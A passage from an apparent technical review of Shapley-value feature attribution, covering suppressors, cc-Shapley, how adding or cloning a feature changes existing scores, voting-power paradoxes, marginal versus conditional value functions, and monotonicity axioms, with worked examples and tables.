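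The reply is that the model does rely on the suppressor. Removing X2 halves the R-squared, and moving the second microphone away from the machine makes the predictions worse. An engineer deciding which equipment to maintain needs a score that reflects this reliance. Haufe and colleagues accept that removing a suppressor hurts performance, but they see this as a reason to distrust tests that judge an attribution method by how far performance drops when the features it ranks highest are removed. The 2021 paper had already distinguished importance as influence on a model from importance as relation to the target. The hum influences the model but is unrelated to the target.

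The reply seems right about models, and the critics also seem right that a score reported alone can easily lead readers to the wrong conclusion about the world. But the critics' condition is too strict as a general rule. In the XOR example, neither flip is associated with the target on its own, so a method that gives each flip its 1/2 violates the condition. The review session is not associated with exam points either, even though it adds two points to every attendee's result.

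Gjølbye and colleagues, from the same research group, built an XOR-like task with two interacting features and a suppressor. They count the interacting features as important and the suppressor as a false positive. A test of each feature's association with the label cannot make this distinction, because none of the three features predicts the label alone. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one case with a linear model, then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across similar training cases. In the XOR task, it gave the suppressor a score close to zero, whereas LIME and a version of SHAP gave it a substantial score.

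For an ordinary linear regression, the older method that PatternLocal extends scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. This gives X1 a score of 1 and the hum a score of 0. In a least-squares fit, that covariance always equals the feature's covariance with the target, so X1 scores 1 both before and after the hum is added. Because the method scores each feature without regard to the others, it gives the suppressor no credit, but it also doesn't show that X1 becomes more useful with it.

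A causal criterion separates the cases better. Janssen and colleagues propose that a feature should have positive importance only if it causes the target, the target causes it, or the two share a cause. The XOR flips meet this condition because they determine the target, but the hum doesn't meet it.

Martin and Haufe propose a Shapley-style score that uses causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading, and diabetes adds 40. Their numbers imply that a reading of 125 means an 81% chance of diabetes after 30 grams of carbohydrate, but only 3% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

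The cc-Shapley score treats the other features as values set by hand. Setting glucose this way breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose is still easier to interpret when breakfast is fixed, and its score still includes that benefit. If X2 is the disturbance itself, the same calculation with R-squared leaves X1 at 3/4 and lowers X2 from 1/4 to 0. X1 therefore gains importance when X2 is added, even under a rule that gives X2, the suppressor, none.

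The scores now sum to 3/4 although the two features explain everything, so cc-Shapley gives up efficiency. It also requires a causal graph that includes every common cause. A microphone that records the hum doesn't cause it, so setting the microphone's reading by hand would reveal nothing about the noise in X1. If the hum is missing from the graph, X1's score stays at 1/2.

### An experiment with watermarks

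These arguments assume that a high score for an uninformative feature reflects something the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training image classifiers on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor, since a model might learn to subtract it from the animal underneath. The third had no watermarks.

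The first group of models clearly learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of classification accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The marked area received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent.

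This happened in all three groups, including the models that had never seen a watermark in training. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark was informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area was less important in the models trained with uninformative watermarks than in the models trained without any. If suppression were the main cause, its importance should have been higher.

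Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to how conspicuous a part of an image is. When they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the models performed about as well as before, but two of the methods gave the marked area less importance with the watermark than without it.

The experiment is a weaker test of suppression than of informativeness, because learning to handle the watermark improved performance only slightly. On pictures with uninformative watermarks, models trained on such pictures had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.871 for models that had never seen a watermark. A suppressor as useful as the second microphone might have changed the attribution scores more clearly. Even so, a high score for an uninformative part of an image does not show that the model uses it as a suppressor, since these methods gave much the same score when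 the model had learned nothing about that part.

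## A formula for the direction of change in Shapley values

Adding a second blood pressure reading lowered the Shapley importance of the first, while adding a second, noisy microphone raised the importance of the first microphone, although the correlation was 0.5 in both cases. A short formula gives the direction and size of such changes in Shapley values.

### Deriving the formula

Call the existing feature i and the new one j, and let S be any set of the other features. The pairwise term for S is

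d(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is i's marginal contribution to S when j is already present, minus its marginal contribution to S without j. It is negative if j makes i partly redundant and positive if the two have synergy.

Now put all n features, including j, in a random order. Deleting j leaves a random order of the original features, so one can compare i's contribution before and after the addition within the same order. If j comes after i, the features ahead of i are the same in both cases, and so is i's contribution. If j comes before i, the features ahead of i are S and j instead of S alone, and i's contribution changes by d(S). With s features in S, the probability that exactly S and j come before i is (s + 1)!(n − s − 2)!/n!. Averaging over all orders gives

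change in φ(i) = Σ [ (s + 1)! (n − s − 2)! / n! ] × d(S)

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j.

The weights sum to 1/2, because j comes before i in half of all orders. If v ranges from 0 to 1 and never falls as a set grows, every pairwise term lies between −1 and 1, so one new feature can move an old feature's score by at most 1/2 in either direction. Two earlier examples reach these limits. Adding a copy of a coin flip lowered the original's score from 1 to 1/2, and adding the second XOR flip raised the first flip's score from 0 to 1/2.

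The sets of size s have a combined weight of (s + 1)/(n(n − 1)), so larger sizes count for more. With 20 features, the empty set has a weight of 1/380, while the set of all 18 other features has a weight of 19/380. Testing two features for overlap without the others present is therefore a poor guide to how one will affect the other's score in a dataset with many features.

We can also write the change in terms of Harsanyi dividends, a concept from game theory. The dividend of a set is the part of its value that the smaller sets inside it don't account for, so the dividend of a pair is its synergy. Abe and Nakada (2021) explain in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games* that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the set. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives the same result for features. A feature's importance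 is its own value, plus half of the dividend of each pair it belongs to, plus a third of the dividend of each triple, and so on. Adding j creates dividends for sets that contain j and leaves the other dividends unchanged, so the change in i's score is i's share of the dividends of sets that contain both i and j.

### What the signs of the pairwise terms imply

Feature i's score falls if all the pairwise terms are negative, rises if all are positive, and stays the same if all are zero. A null feature has only zero pairwise terms, so adding or removing it changes no other score, as *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) notes. A useful feature can also leave the other scores unchanged, as the independent feature with an additive effect did.

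When the value function is mutual information, two conditions on the new feature j determine the sign of the change in advance. The first is that j is independent of all the existing features taken together. Janssen and colleagues prove that the pairwise terms are then never negative. When j is independent of the features in S, the information j adds about the target equals the information that the target and S together carry about j, which cannot shrink as S grows. Adding an independent feature therefore never lowers an existing feature's score. The same is true when the value function is explained variance.

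The second condition is that the new feature is independent of the others once the target is known, as with symptoms that have nothing in common except the disease that causes them. *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) shows that each feature then adds less information the more features are already present. The pairwise terms are therefore never positive, so a new symptom cannot raise the score of an old one.

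With mutual information, then, a fall in an old score proves that the new feature is not independent of the existing ones. But an unchanged score doesn't prove independence, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose three records each contain the same two coin flips, plus one private flip. The target consists of the two shared flips and whether the number of heads among the three private flips is odd or even. Any two records reveal 2 bits of the target, and Shapley values give each record 1 bit. Adding the third record raises the total to 3 bits, so each record still gets 1 bit. The pairwise term for the empty set is −2, because the first and third records both contain the two shared flips. Once the second record is present, the first and third together reveal the odd-or-even bit, so the term is +1. The weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so the change is zero.

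*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes an interaction index that could be mistaken for this change. The index compares i's Shapley value in a game where j is always present with its value in a game where j is absent. Because j is then present in every order instead of half of them, the weights sum to 1 and are divided equally among the set sizes. For the first and third records, the index is −1/2, although adding the third record leaves the first record's score unchanged.

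### Cloning one of the XOR flips

In the XOR example, the flips X1 and X2 each have a Shapley importance of 1/2. Adding a clone of X1 makes n equal to 3, and the formula then has only two terms for each original flip.

| Existing feature | Term for the empty set (weight 1/6) | Term for the set holding the other flip (weight 1/3) | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/6 |
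| X2 | 1 | 0 | +1/6 | 2/3 |

The clone gets 1/6, the same as X1. Pries and colleagues report the same scores for this dataset. X2's score rises because it now has a partner ahead of it in 2/3 of the orders instead of 1/2. So the redundant feature lowers the score of the feature it copies, X1, but raises that of a third feature, X2, as the copies of f1 did in the protein example.

The dividends give the same result. The pairs {X1, X2} and {clone, X2} each have a dividend of 1. The three features together are still worth 1, so the triple has a dividend of −1. X2 therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

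X1 lost two thirds of its score here, whereas the original lost half in the simplest coin-flip example. Pries and colleagues prove that a clone can never raise the original's score. Their proof also shows that the loss depends on the size of the sets to which the original contributes, because each contribution to a set of s other features keeps a fraction (n − 1 − s)/n of its previous weight. If a dataset of ten features gains a clone, n is 11. When all ten features are perfect predictors, the original contributes only when it comes first, and it keeps 10/11 of its score. When the target is an XOR of ten flips, the original contributes only when it comes last, and it keeps 1/11. A feature that contributes the same amount to every set loses exactly half.

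### Three bits and the choice of value function

The next example uses the same kind of clone, but the third feature's score changes under one value function and not under others. The target is a whole number from 0 to 7, with each value equally likely. The features X1, X2 and X3 are its three binary digits, with X1 the least significant, so they are independent and together determine the target.

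Pries and colleagues use the Berkelmans-Pries dependency measure as their value function. It is the average shift in the target's probability distribution from learning a set of features, divided by the average shift from learning the target itself. One digit has a value of 4/7, two have 6/7 and all three have 1. The first digit added therefore contributes 4/7, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7. These contributions average to 1/3, which is each digit's Shapley importance.

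When a clone of X1 is added, the pairwise term for X2 and the clone is −2/7 for the empty set, −1/7 for the set containing only X3, and zero for the sets that already contain X1. The first two terms each have a weight of 1/12, so the Shapley value of X2 falls by 1/28, from 0.333 to 0.298.

With mutual information, each digit adds exactly 1 bit regardless of which other digits are present. The pairwise terms between X2 and the clone are therefore all zero, and X2's Shapley value stays at 1 bit. Only the first row of the table below comes from Pries and colleagues. The other two rows come from applying the Shapley formula to the same data with different value functions.

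| Value function | X1, before and after | X2, before and after | X3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0.333 → 0.202 | 0.333 → 0.298 | 0.333 → 0.298 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| R-squared | 0.048 → 0.024 | 0.190 → 0.190 | 0.762 → 0.762 |

The data are identical in all three rows, so the fall in X2's score comes from the choice of value function. Under the Berkelmans-Pries measure, independent digits have diminishing returns, and cloning X1 makes X2 more likely to be added late. Even adding an independent digit lowers the scores of the others. X1 and X2 each score 3/7 when they are the only features in the dataset, and 1/3 after X3 is added.

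The measure is working correctly here, since the first digit does shift the distribution most. But it would be wrong to infer from the fall in X2's score that X2 overlaps with X1. That inference is valid for mutual information and explained variance, where adding an independent feature cannot lower a score, but not for every value function.

### Each feature changes the other by the same amount

Swapping i and j changes neither the pairwise term nor the weights, so adding j changes i's Shapley value by exactly as much as adding i changes j's. In the XOR example, adding the clone raises X2's Shapley value by 1/6. When X1 is the only other feature, the clone's value is 0, and adding X2 raises it to 1/6.

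Roger Myerson introduced this property, called balanced contributions, in 1980. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, describe it as a fairness requirement on what players contribute to one another. Myerson showed that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that has it. The argument starts with one feature, where efficiency fixes the score at v({1}). With two features, balanced contributions fix the difference between the scores and efficiency fixes their sum, so there is only one solution. The same reasoning extends to three features, then four, and so on.

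Efficiency also fixes the combined change in all the existing scores. The total value rises by the newcomer's leave-one-out importance, and the newcomer receives its own Shapley value. The existing features together therefore gain

leave-one-out importance of j − Shapley importance of j

and lose if this is negative. The clone in the XOR example has a leave-one-out importance of 0 and a Shapley importance of 1/6, so the existing scores fall by 1/6 in total: X1 loses 1/3 and X2 gains 1/6.

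Other attribution methods can have unequal effects in the two directions. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how much one feature influences another's score in a fixed model, where removing a feature means setting it to a baseline value. One of their examples is the model x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of zero. If both inputs equal 1, the output is 2, and three local methods give these results:

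| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Effect of x₂ on x₁'s score | Effect of x₁ on x₂'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output at that point. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Its scores sum to the output, so it is efficient. By Myerson's theorem, an efficient method that differs from Shapley values must violate balanced contributions somewhere, as integrated gradients does here. Baniecki and colleagues treat the asymmetry as useful information about direction. Because x₂ enters the model as a square, the slope with respect to x₂ is more sensitive to x₁ than the slope with respect to x₁ is to x₂.

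### Games in which nobody loses from a newcomer

A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Equivalently, no pairwise term is negative, so a newcomer never lowers an existing player's Shapley value. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2007) proves this by deleting the newcomers from each order, the same step that produced the formula above.

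In 1990, Yves Sprumont studied the question more generally, asking which games allow a population monotonic scheme, a way to divide the value of every coalition so that no member's share falls when the coalition grows. *On the Population Monotonicity of Independent Set Games* (2022) credits him with proving that every convex game has such a scheme. Abe and Nakada point out that Sprumont also found a weaker condition under which Shapley values form one. This condition requires marginal contributions to grow only on average over a coalition's members, so a few negative pairwise terms need not lower anyone's score.

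Even in a convex game, a player's share can fall under some division rules when another player joins. Andreescu and Šunić give a convex game with four players in which player 1's share under a rule called the τ-value falls from 1.71 to 1.64 when player 4 joins. The τ-value is a compromise between what a player could earn alone and what the full group would lose without that player. In this game, every pairwise term between players 1 and 4 is zero, and player 1's Shapley value is 5/3 both before and after player 4 joins. Redundancy between the two players therefore does not explain the fall in the τ-value.

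People and institutions can refuse to admit a newcomer or leave the group, so a guarantee that existing members won't lose when someone joins matters to them. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, study pools in which countries or insurers share the risk of large losses, such as hurricane damage. They regard this guarantee as the most natural fairness requirement after stability, and report that the Shapley rule does not always provide it. They therefore look for conditions under which other rules do.

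Prediction problems are rarely convex, because any useful feature with a clone violates the condition. It is also less clear why features should have such a guarantee. Pries and colleagues discuss a related requirement, that no player should get less than it could earn alone, and observe that features have no free will and cannot decide to leave.

### The paradox of new members

Long before Shapley values became popular in machine learning, political scientists found that a newcomer can raise existing scores. In a vote, a set of voters is worth 1 if it has enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 otherwise. A voter's Shapley value is the share of arrival orders in which that voter turns a losing set into a winning one. In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) showed that an old member's power can grow when a new member joins, though one might expect it to shrink, and called this the paradox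 of new members. They found real instances in the US Electoral College and in the Council of Ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

*Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) gives an example in which three voters have 3, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 5 to pass. The first voter has a veto because the other two have only 4 votes together. A fourth voter then joins with 1 vote, and a proposal still needs 5. No set of the original voters gains or loses the ability to pass a proposal, so the change formula applies exactly.

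| Voter | Votes | Shapley value with three voters | Shapley value with four voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 1/12 |

The newcomer, voter 4, can replace voter 1 when voters 2 and 3 are both in favour, so voter 1 loses the veto. This gives a single pairwise term of −1 for voter 1, with a weight of 1/4. For voter 2, the only non-zero term is +1, with a weight of 1/12. This term is positive because voters 2 and 4 have synergy when voter 3 is present, since those three can now win without voter 1.

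Drouvelis and colleagues also tested whether people gain in this way when they bargain over money. They had 160 students negotiate in groups over how to divide 120 points, and one randomly chosen member at a time made a proposal. Their bargaining model predicted that the newcomer would raise the average earnings of voters 2 and 3 from 1 point to about 30. The students' earnings moved in the predicted direction.

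The best-known case is Luxembourg. In 1958, it had 1 vote in the Council, the other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Because the other members all had even numbers of votes, their votes for a proposal could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Luxembourg was therefore a null player, with no voting power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, calculate the probability that each member would be decisive if all members voted at random. For Luxembourg, this probability rose from 0 to 0.0195 (5 of the 256 ways in which the other eight members could vote) in 1973, when the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined.

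But the weights and the threshold changed in 1973 too. Luxembourg now had 2 votes, the other founders had 10 or 5 each, and a proposal needed 41 of 58 votes. Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

How much the newcomers themselves contributed depends on what we hold fixed. If the six founders alone had used the new weights and kept the threshold at about 71% of their 42 votes, they would have needed 30 votes. Luxembourg would still have had no power, because it could be decisive only if other members supplied 28 or 29 votes, and their votes came in multiples of five. On that comparison, admitting the newcomers raised Luxembourg's power. If the founders had also needed 41 votes, each would have had a veto and Luxembourg's Shapley value would have been 1/6, so admitting the newcomers would have lowered it to 1/105.

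The change formula covers only the second comparison, because it assumes that every set of old members has the same value before and after the newcomer arrives. The same condition applies to features. If adding a feature also changes the value of sets that don't contain it, the pairwise terms account for only part of the change in an old feature's score.

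## Explaining a fixed model, a retrained model or the data

Whether a new feature changes the value of sets that don't contain it depends on what "adding a feature" means. An auditor may leave a trained model unchanged and start scoring a variable that isn't one of its inputs. A developer may add a column to the training data and retrain the model. A researcher may be studying the data rather than any particular model, and measure one more feature, as in the earlier examples with blood pressure readings and coin flips. The same drop in a feature's score can be correct in one of these cases and wrong in another.

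### Two ways to fill in missing features

To calculate local Shapley values, an analyst needs the model's output when only some features are known. Most models can't run on incomplete inputs, so the analyst fills in the absent features with values from the data and averages the outputs. There are two common ways to do this. Let x be the case to explain and X a random case from the data:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

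conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S holds the known values and X_rest the absent features. The marginal value function lets the absent features vary independently of the known ones, while the conditional value function allows only values that occur together with the known ones. ("Marginal" here is unrelated to marginal contributions.) In an example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), a census record lists someone as never married. Marginal sampling may still fill in "husband" as that person's relationship, but conditional sampling would not. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

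The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP proposed the conditional version, but its software used the marginal one as an easier approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal version is the right definition. It treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as marginal sampling assumes.

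### A fixed model and an unused copy

Suppose a model computes f = A × B, where A and B are independent and each has a mean of zero. For an input (a, b), the output is ab. If only A is known, the expected output is a × 0 = 0, and it is also 0 if only B is known. The expected output therefore changes from 0 to ab only when the second feature becomes known, whichever feature that is, so each feature gets a score of ab/2 under either value function. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the split is equal even if a is far larger than b.

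Now the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B that the model doesn't use. Under the marginal value function, learning C never changes the expected output, so C is a null feature with a score of 0, and A and B stay at ab/2. With this value function, adding a variable that a model doesn't use never changes the scores of the other features.

Under the conditional value function, knowing C means knowing B, so A and C together are worth ab, just as A and B are. A contributes ab unless it comes first, so it scores 2ab/3. B contributes only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each scores ab/6. The proportions are the same as when a clone was added to the XOR flips.

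B's score has fallen by two thirds although the model has not changed. The score would therefore mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how strongly the model responds to B.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey records of 25,535 people. They then scored body mass index as a fifth feature, without retraining the model. Its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero, and the other four features became relatively less important.

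*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) takes a new variable into account without giving it a score. It replaces a feature's values with random ones that preserve the feature's relation to the new variable, then records how much the fixed model's error grows. In one simulation, a common cause of some of the features and the target became available only after training. Relative to this variable, one of the model's three features kept its importance, another lost part of it, and the third lost all of it because its only link to the target ran through the common cause. In the product example, B would have no importance relative to C, because C determines B, and A's importance would not change.

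### A retrained model

If the developer retrains the model with C as an input, the result could be

f = A × (wB + (1 − w)C)

for any number w. Because C always equals B, all these models output ab on every real case, and the training data can't favour one over another. The choice of w depends on the training algorithm. If the developer fits a linear regression on the products A × B and A × C, a penalty on squared coefficients leads to w = 1/2. The lasso's penalty is the same for every w between 0 and 1.

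Marginal scores depend on w. When only A and B are known, C averages to zero and the expected output is w × ab. When only A and C are known, it is (1 − w) × ab. Averaging over the orders gives A a score of ab/2, B a score of w × ab/2 and C a score of (1 − w) × ab/2. B keeps its old score if w is 1, drops to zero if w is 0, and triples if w is 3, in which case C gets −ab.

The change formula does not cover this case. Retraining changes the value of the set {A, B} from ab to w × ab, even though the set does not contain C. In the new model, every pairwise term between B and C is zero, so the change in B's importance comes entirely from the retraining.

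The table gives all scores as multiples of ab. In the last row, the target is A × B and the value function is R-squared, so the scores are shares of the target's variance.

| What the scores describe | Value function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, C not listed | either | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Original model, C listed | marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Original model, C listed | conditional | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
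| Retrained model | marginal | 1/2 | w/2 | (1 − w)/2 |
| Retrained model | conditional | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Data, no particular model | R-squared | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Adding an unused variable to the list of features doesn't change marginal scores, but retraining the model can, even if its predictions stay the same. Conditional scores have the opposite weakness, since they depend on the list of features but not on w.

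*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for models whose predictions are close but not identical. The mean squared differences between two models' conditional Shapley values, summed over all features, can't exceed the mean squared difference between the models' predictions. Marginal scores have no such guarantee when features depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ and X₂ are near-copies and the model is (1 + α)X₁ + (1 − α)X₂ + X₃. As α goes from 0 to 1, the predictions barely change, but the marginal score of X₁ doubles. Miroshnikov and colleagues work at a lender, which US law requires to tell rejected applicants why, and they warn that this instability may cause trouble when a company retrains its models periodically.

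The conditional rows match the last row because the model's conditional scores equal the target's when the target is the model's output plus independent noise. A good model's conditional scores therefore describe the data more than they describe the model.

### The objection that the analyst shapes the explanation

Kumar and colleagues use a similar example to argue against conditional scores. The explanation depends on which variables the analyst counts as separate features, even when the model's predictions stay the same. In the product example, B alone got ab/2, but B and C together get only ab/3, so adding their scores doesn't restore the original result. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is an innocent-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores for B, depending on whether they count C as a feature.

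In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object for a similar reason. They argue that a feature the model never uses must get a score of zero. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten features, yet conditional sampling gave the other seven non-zero scores. An auditor who saw such a score for a protected attribute might wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

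Defenders of conditional scores reply that marginal scores share the extrapolation problem of permutation importance. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that marginal scores rely on combinations of values far from the real data. The retrained product model is an extreme case, since w affects the output only when B and C differ, and they never do. Kumar and colleagues accept this criticism too, and call the choice between the value functions a "catch-22". They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that a popular SHAP algorithm feeds them, so the explanations look fair.

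Giving credit to an unused feature can also be useful. If w is 0, the retrained model uses only C, and B's marginal score is zero. But if B is race and C is a neighbourhood code that reveals it, an auditor may well want B to have a positive score. Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor checks whether the model uses an attribute. This auditor checks whether the model's predictions carry information about the attribute, which they can do even if the model doesn't use it.

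*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) argues that the conditional approach assumes causation from correlation and "should be avoided". That is a good reason not to read B's conditional score as the effect of changing B, but a general ban seems too strong, because the score can accurately measure information.

In practice, conditional scores also require an estimate of how the absent features behave given every possible set of known ones, and a poor estimate can itself change the scores when a feature is added. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the simplest method, which averages the model's output over training cases that match the known values exactly. If every value in the case to explain is unique, any one of them identifies the case, and all n features get equal scores. Adding a column of random numbers would then cut each score to n/(n + 1) of its previous size. With the true conditional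 distributions, adding a column of independent noise would leave the existing scores unchanged.

Researchers still disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, says the conditional version has become standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats the two as measures of different quantities. This seems the best reading, so a report of SHAP scores is incomplete unless it names the value function.

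### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues defend conditional sampling but reject the symmetry axiom, which forces B and C to share credit equally. They argue that if B causes C, one might want to give B all the importance. Their asymmetric Shapley values take a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions across orders, instead of weighting all orders equally. Any choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and the null-feature property. The analyst can allow only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives more credit to root causes, or only those in which effects come first, which gives more credit to immediate causes.

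With conditional sampling and equal weight on every permitted order, the product example gives these multiples of ab:

| Permitted orders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B before C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C before B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C always last | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues write that if C is known to be an effect of B, asymmetric values give A and B the same scores they had before C was added. The second row shows that this isn't true in general. C's score is zero, but adding C still lowers B's score from 1/2 to 1/3, because A completes the product in the order B, C, A, and that order has the same weight as the other two. The original scores return only if C always comes last or immediately after B.

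Their other complaint is that the scores depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. The table supports this, since B's score ranges from 0 to 1/2 with the same model and data. But the analyst has to state the causal assumption openly, whereas the usual Shapley value uses equal weights whether or not they make sense.

The assumption can matter a great deal. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value, but it received the largest score when they required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as marital status and occupation. The model may use sex mostly through features that sex affects, and those features get the credit in the usual scores.

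Genomics has a similar problem. Genes often add little to a prediction that already uses cancer stage, so researchers may conclude that genes are irrelevant. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) use data on 845 colorectal cancer patients and place genes before disease stage in the causal order, because genes may affect survival through stage. They use conditional sampling, reasoning that accounting for the direction of a dependence requires accounting for the dependence itself. *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package, calculates such scores from a partial causal order that the user supplies.

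### The scientist and the engineer

Catav and colleagues contrast an engineer studying a model with a scientist studying a disease, and the same distinction applies to single cases. A customer refused credit wants to know how the lender's model reached its decision, while a patient with a suspicious scan wants to know where the tumour is.

For the engineer and the customer, B's importance should not fall to ab/6 in the fixed model. If the engineer retrains the model and w is 1/2, B's importance should fall to ab/4, because the new model responds half as strongly to B. The scientist has little use for either number, since w reflects the training algorithm. If the scientist wants to divide credit for predicting the target, B's importance should fall to 1/6, because C can now take B's place.

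Chen and colleagues tested both purposes. For the first, they trained a model on loan data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This is expected because in a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

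For the second, they took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso model trained on these data, ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. Marginal scores recovered more of the 40 than they had with the lasso when the researchers switched to an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so spreads weight across correlated genes instead of keeping only one. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. In the product example, switching to the elastic net corresponds to choosing an algorithm that sets w to 1/2.

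These results fit the view of Reyero Lobo and colleagues that the purpose of a score decides whether a change due to correlation is a distortion. In their house-price example, someone measuring unique contributions might give the neighbourhood more importance than the number of rooms or the floor area, because it carries information that those two lack. Their framework assumes that no feature is a function of the others, which rules out exact copies, and they suggest filtering out duplicates first. Removing C would return B's score to ab/2. But B and C are interchangeable in the data, so the analyst could just as well remove B. If B is the sensitive attribute, it would then no longer appear in the explanation.

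## Monotonicity axioms and whether importance should ever fall

Filtering out exact duplicates doesn't stop noisy copies from lowering each other's scores. A more radical approach is to require that adding a feature never lowers an existing score. Catav and colleagues adopt this requirement as the elimination axiom. It is one of several properties called monotonicity, and Shapley values have only some of them.

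### Five meanings of monotonicity

Consistency, or strong monotonicity, applies to two models, f and g, with the same features. If feature i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in g as in f, then i's score must be at least as large in g. Shapley values are consistent because they average these contributions with fixed positive weights, so raising a contribution can't lower the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) uses a version based on slopes. If g rises at least as steeply as f with an input everywhere between the baseline and the case to explain, then the input's score per unit of change in that input must be at least as large for g. The paper extends the comparison to pairs of different inputs and proves that, for smooth models, only integrated gradients combines this extended property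 with efficiency, linearity and a score of zero for unused inputs.

Demand monotonicity says that if a model's output never falls as an input increases, then increasing that input should never lower its score. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, want this property for financial models, where a rise in interest rates always lowers the price of a bond and a larger rise should get more of the blame. They show that integrated gradients lacks it. For example, two resistors of x₁ and x₂ ohms wired in parallel have a combined resistance of x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). If both start at 1 ohm and x₁ increases to 3, the combined resistance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With a baseline of zero, the integrated-gradients score of x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19, while its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

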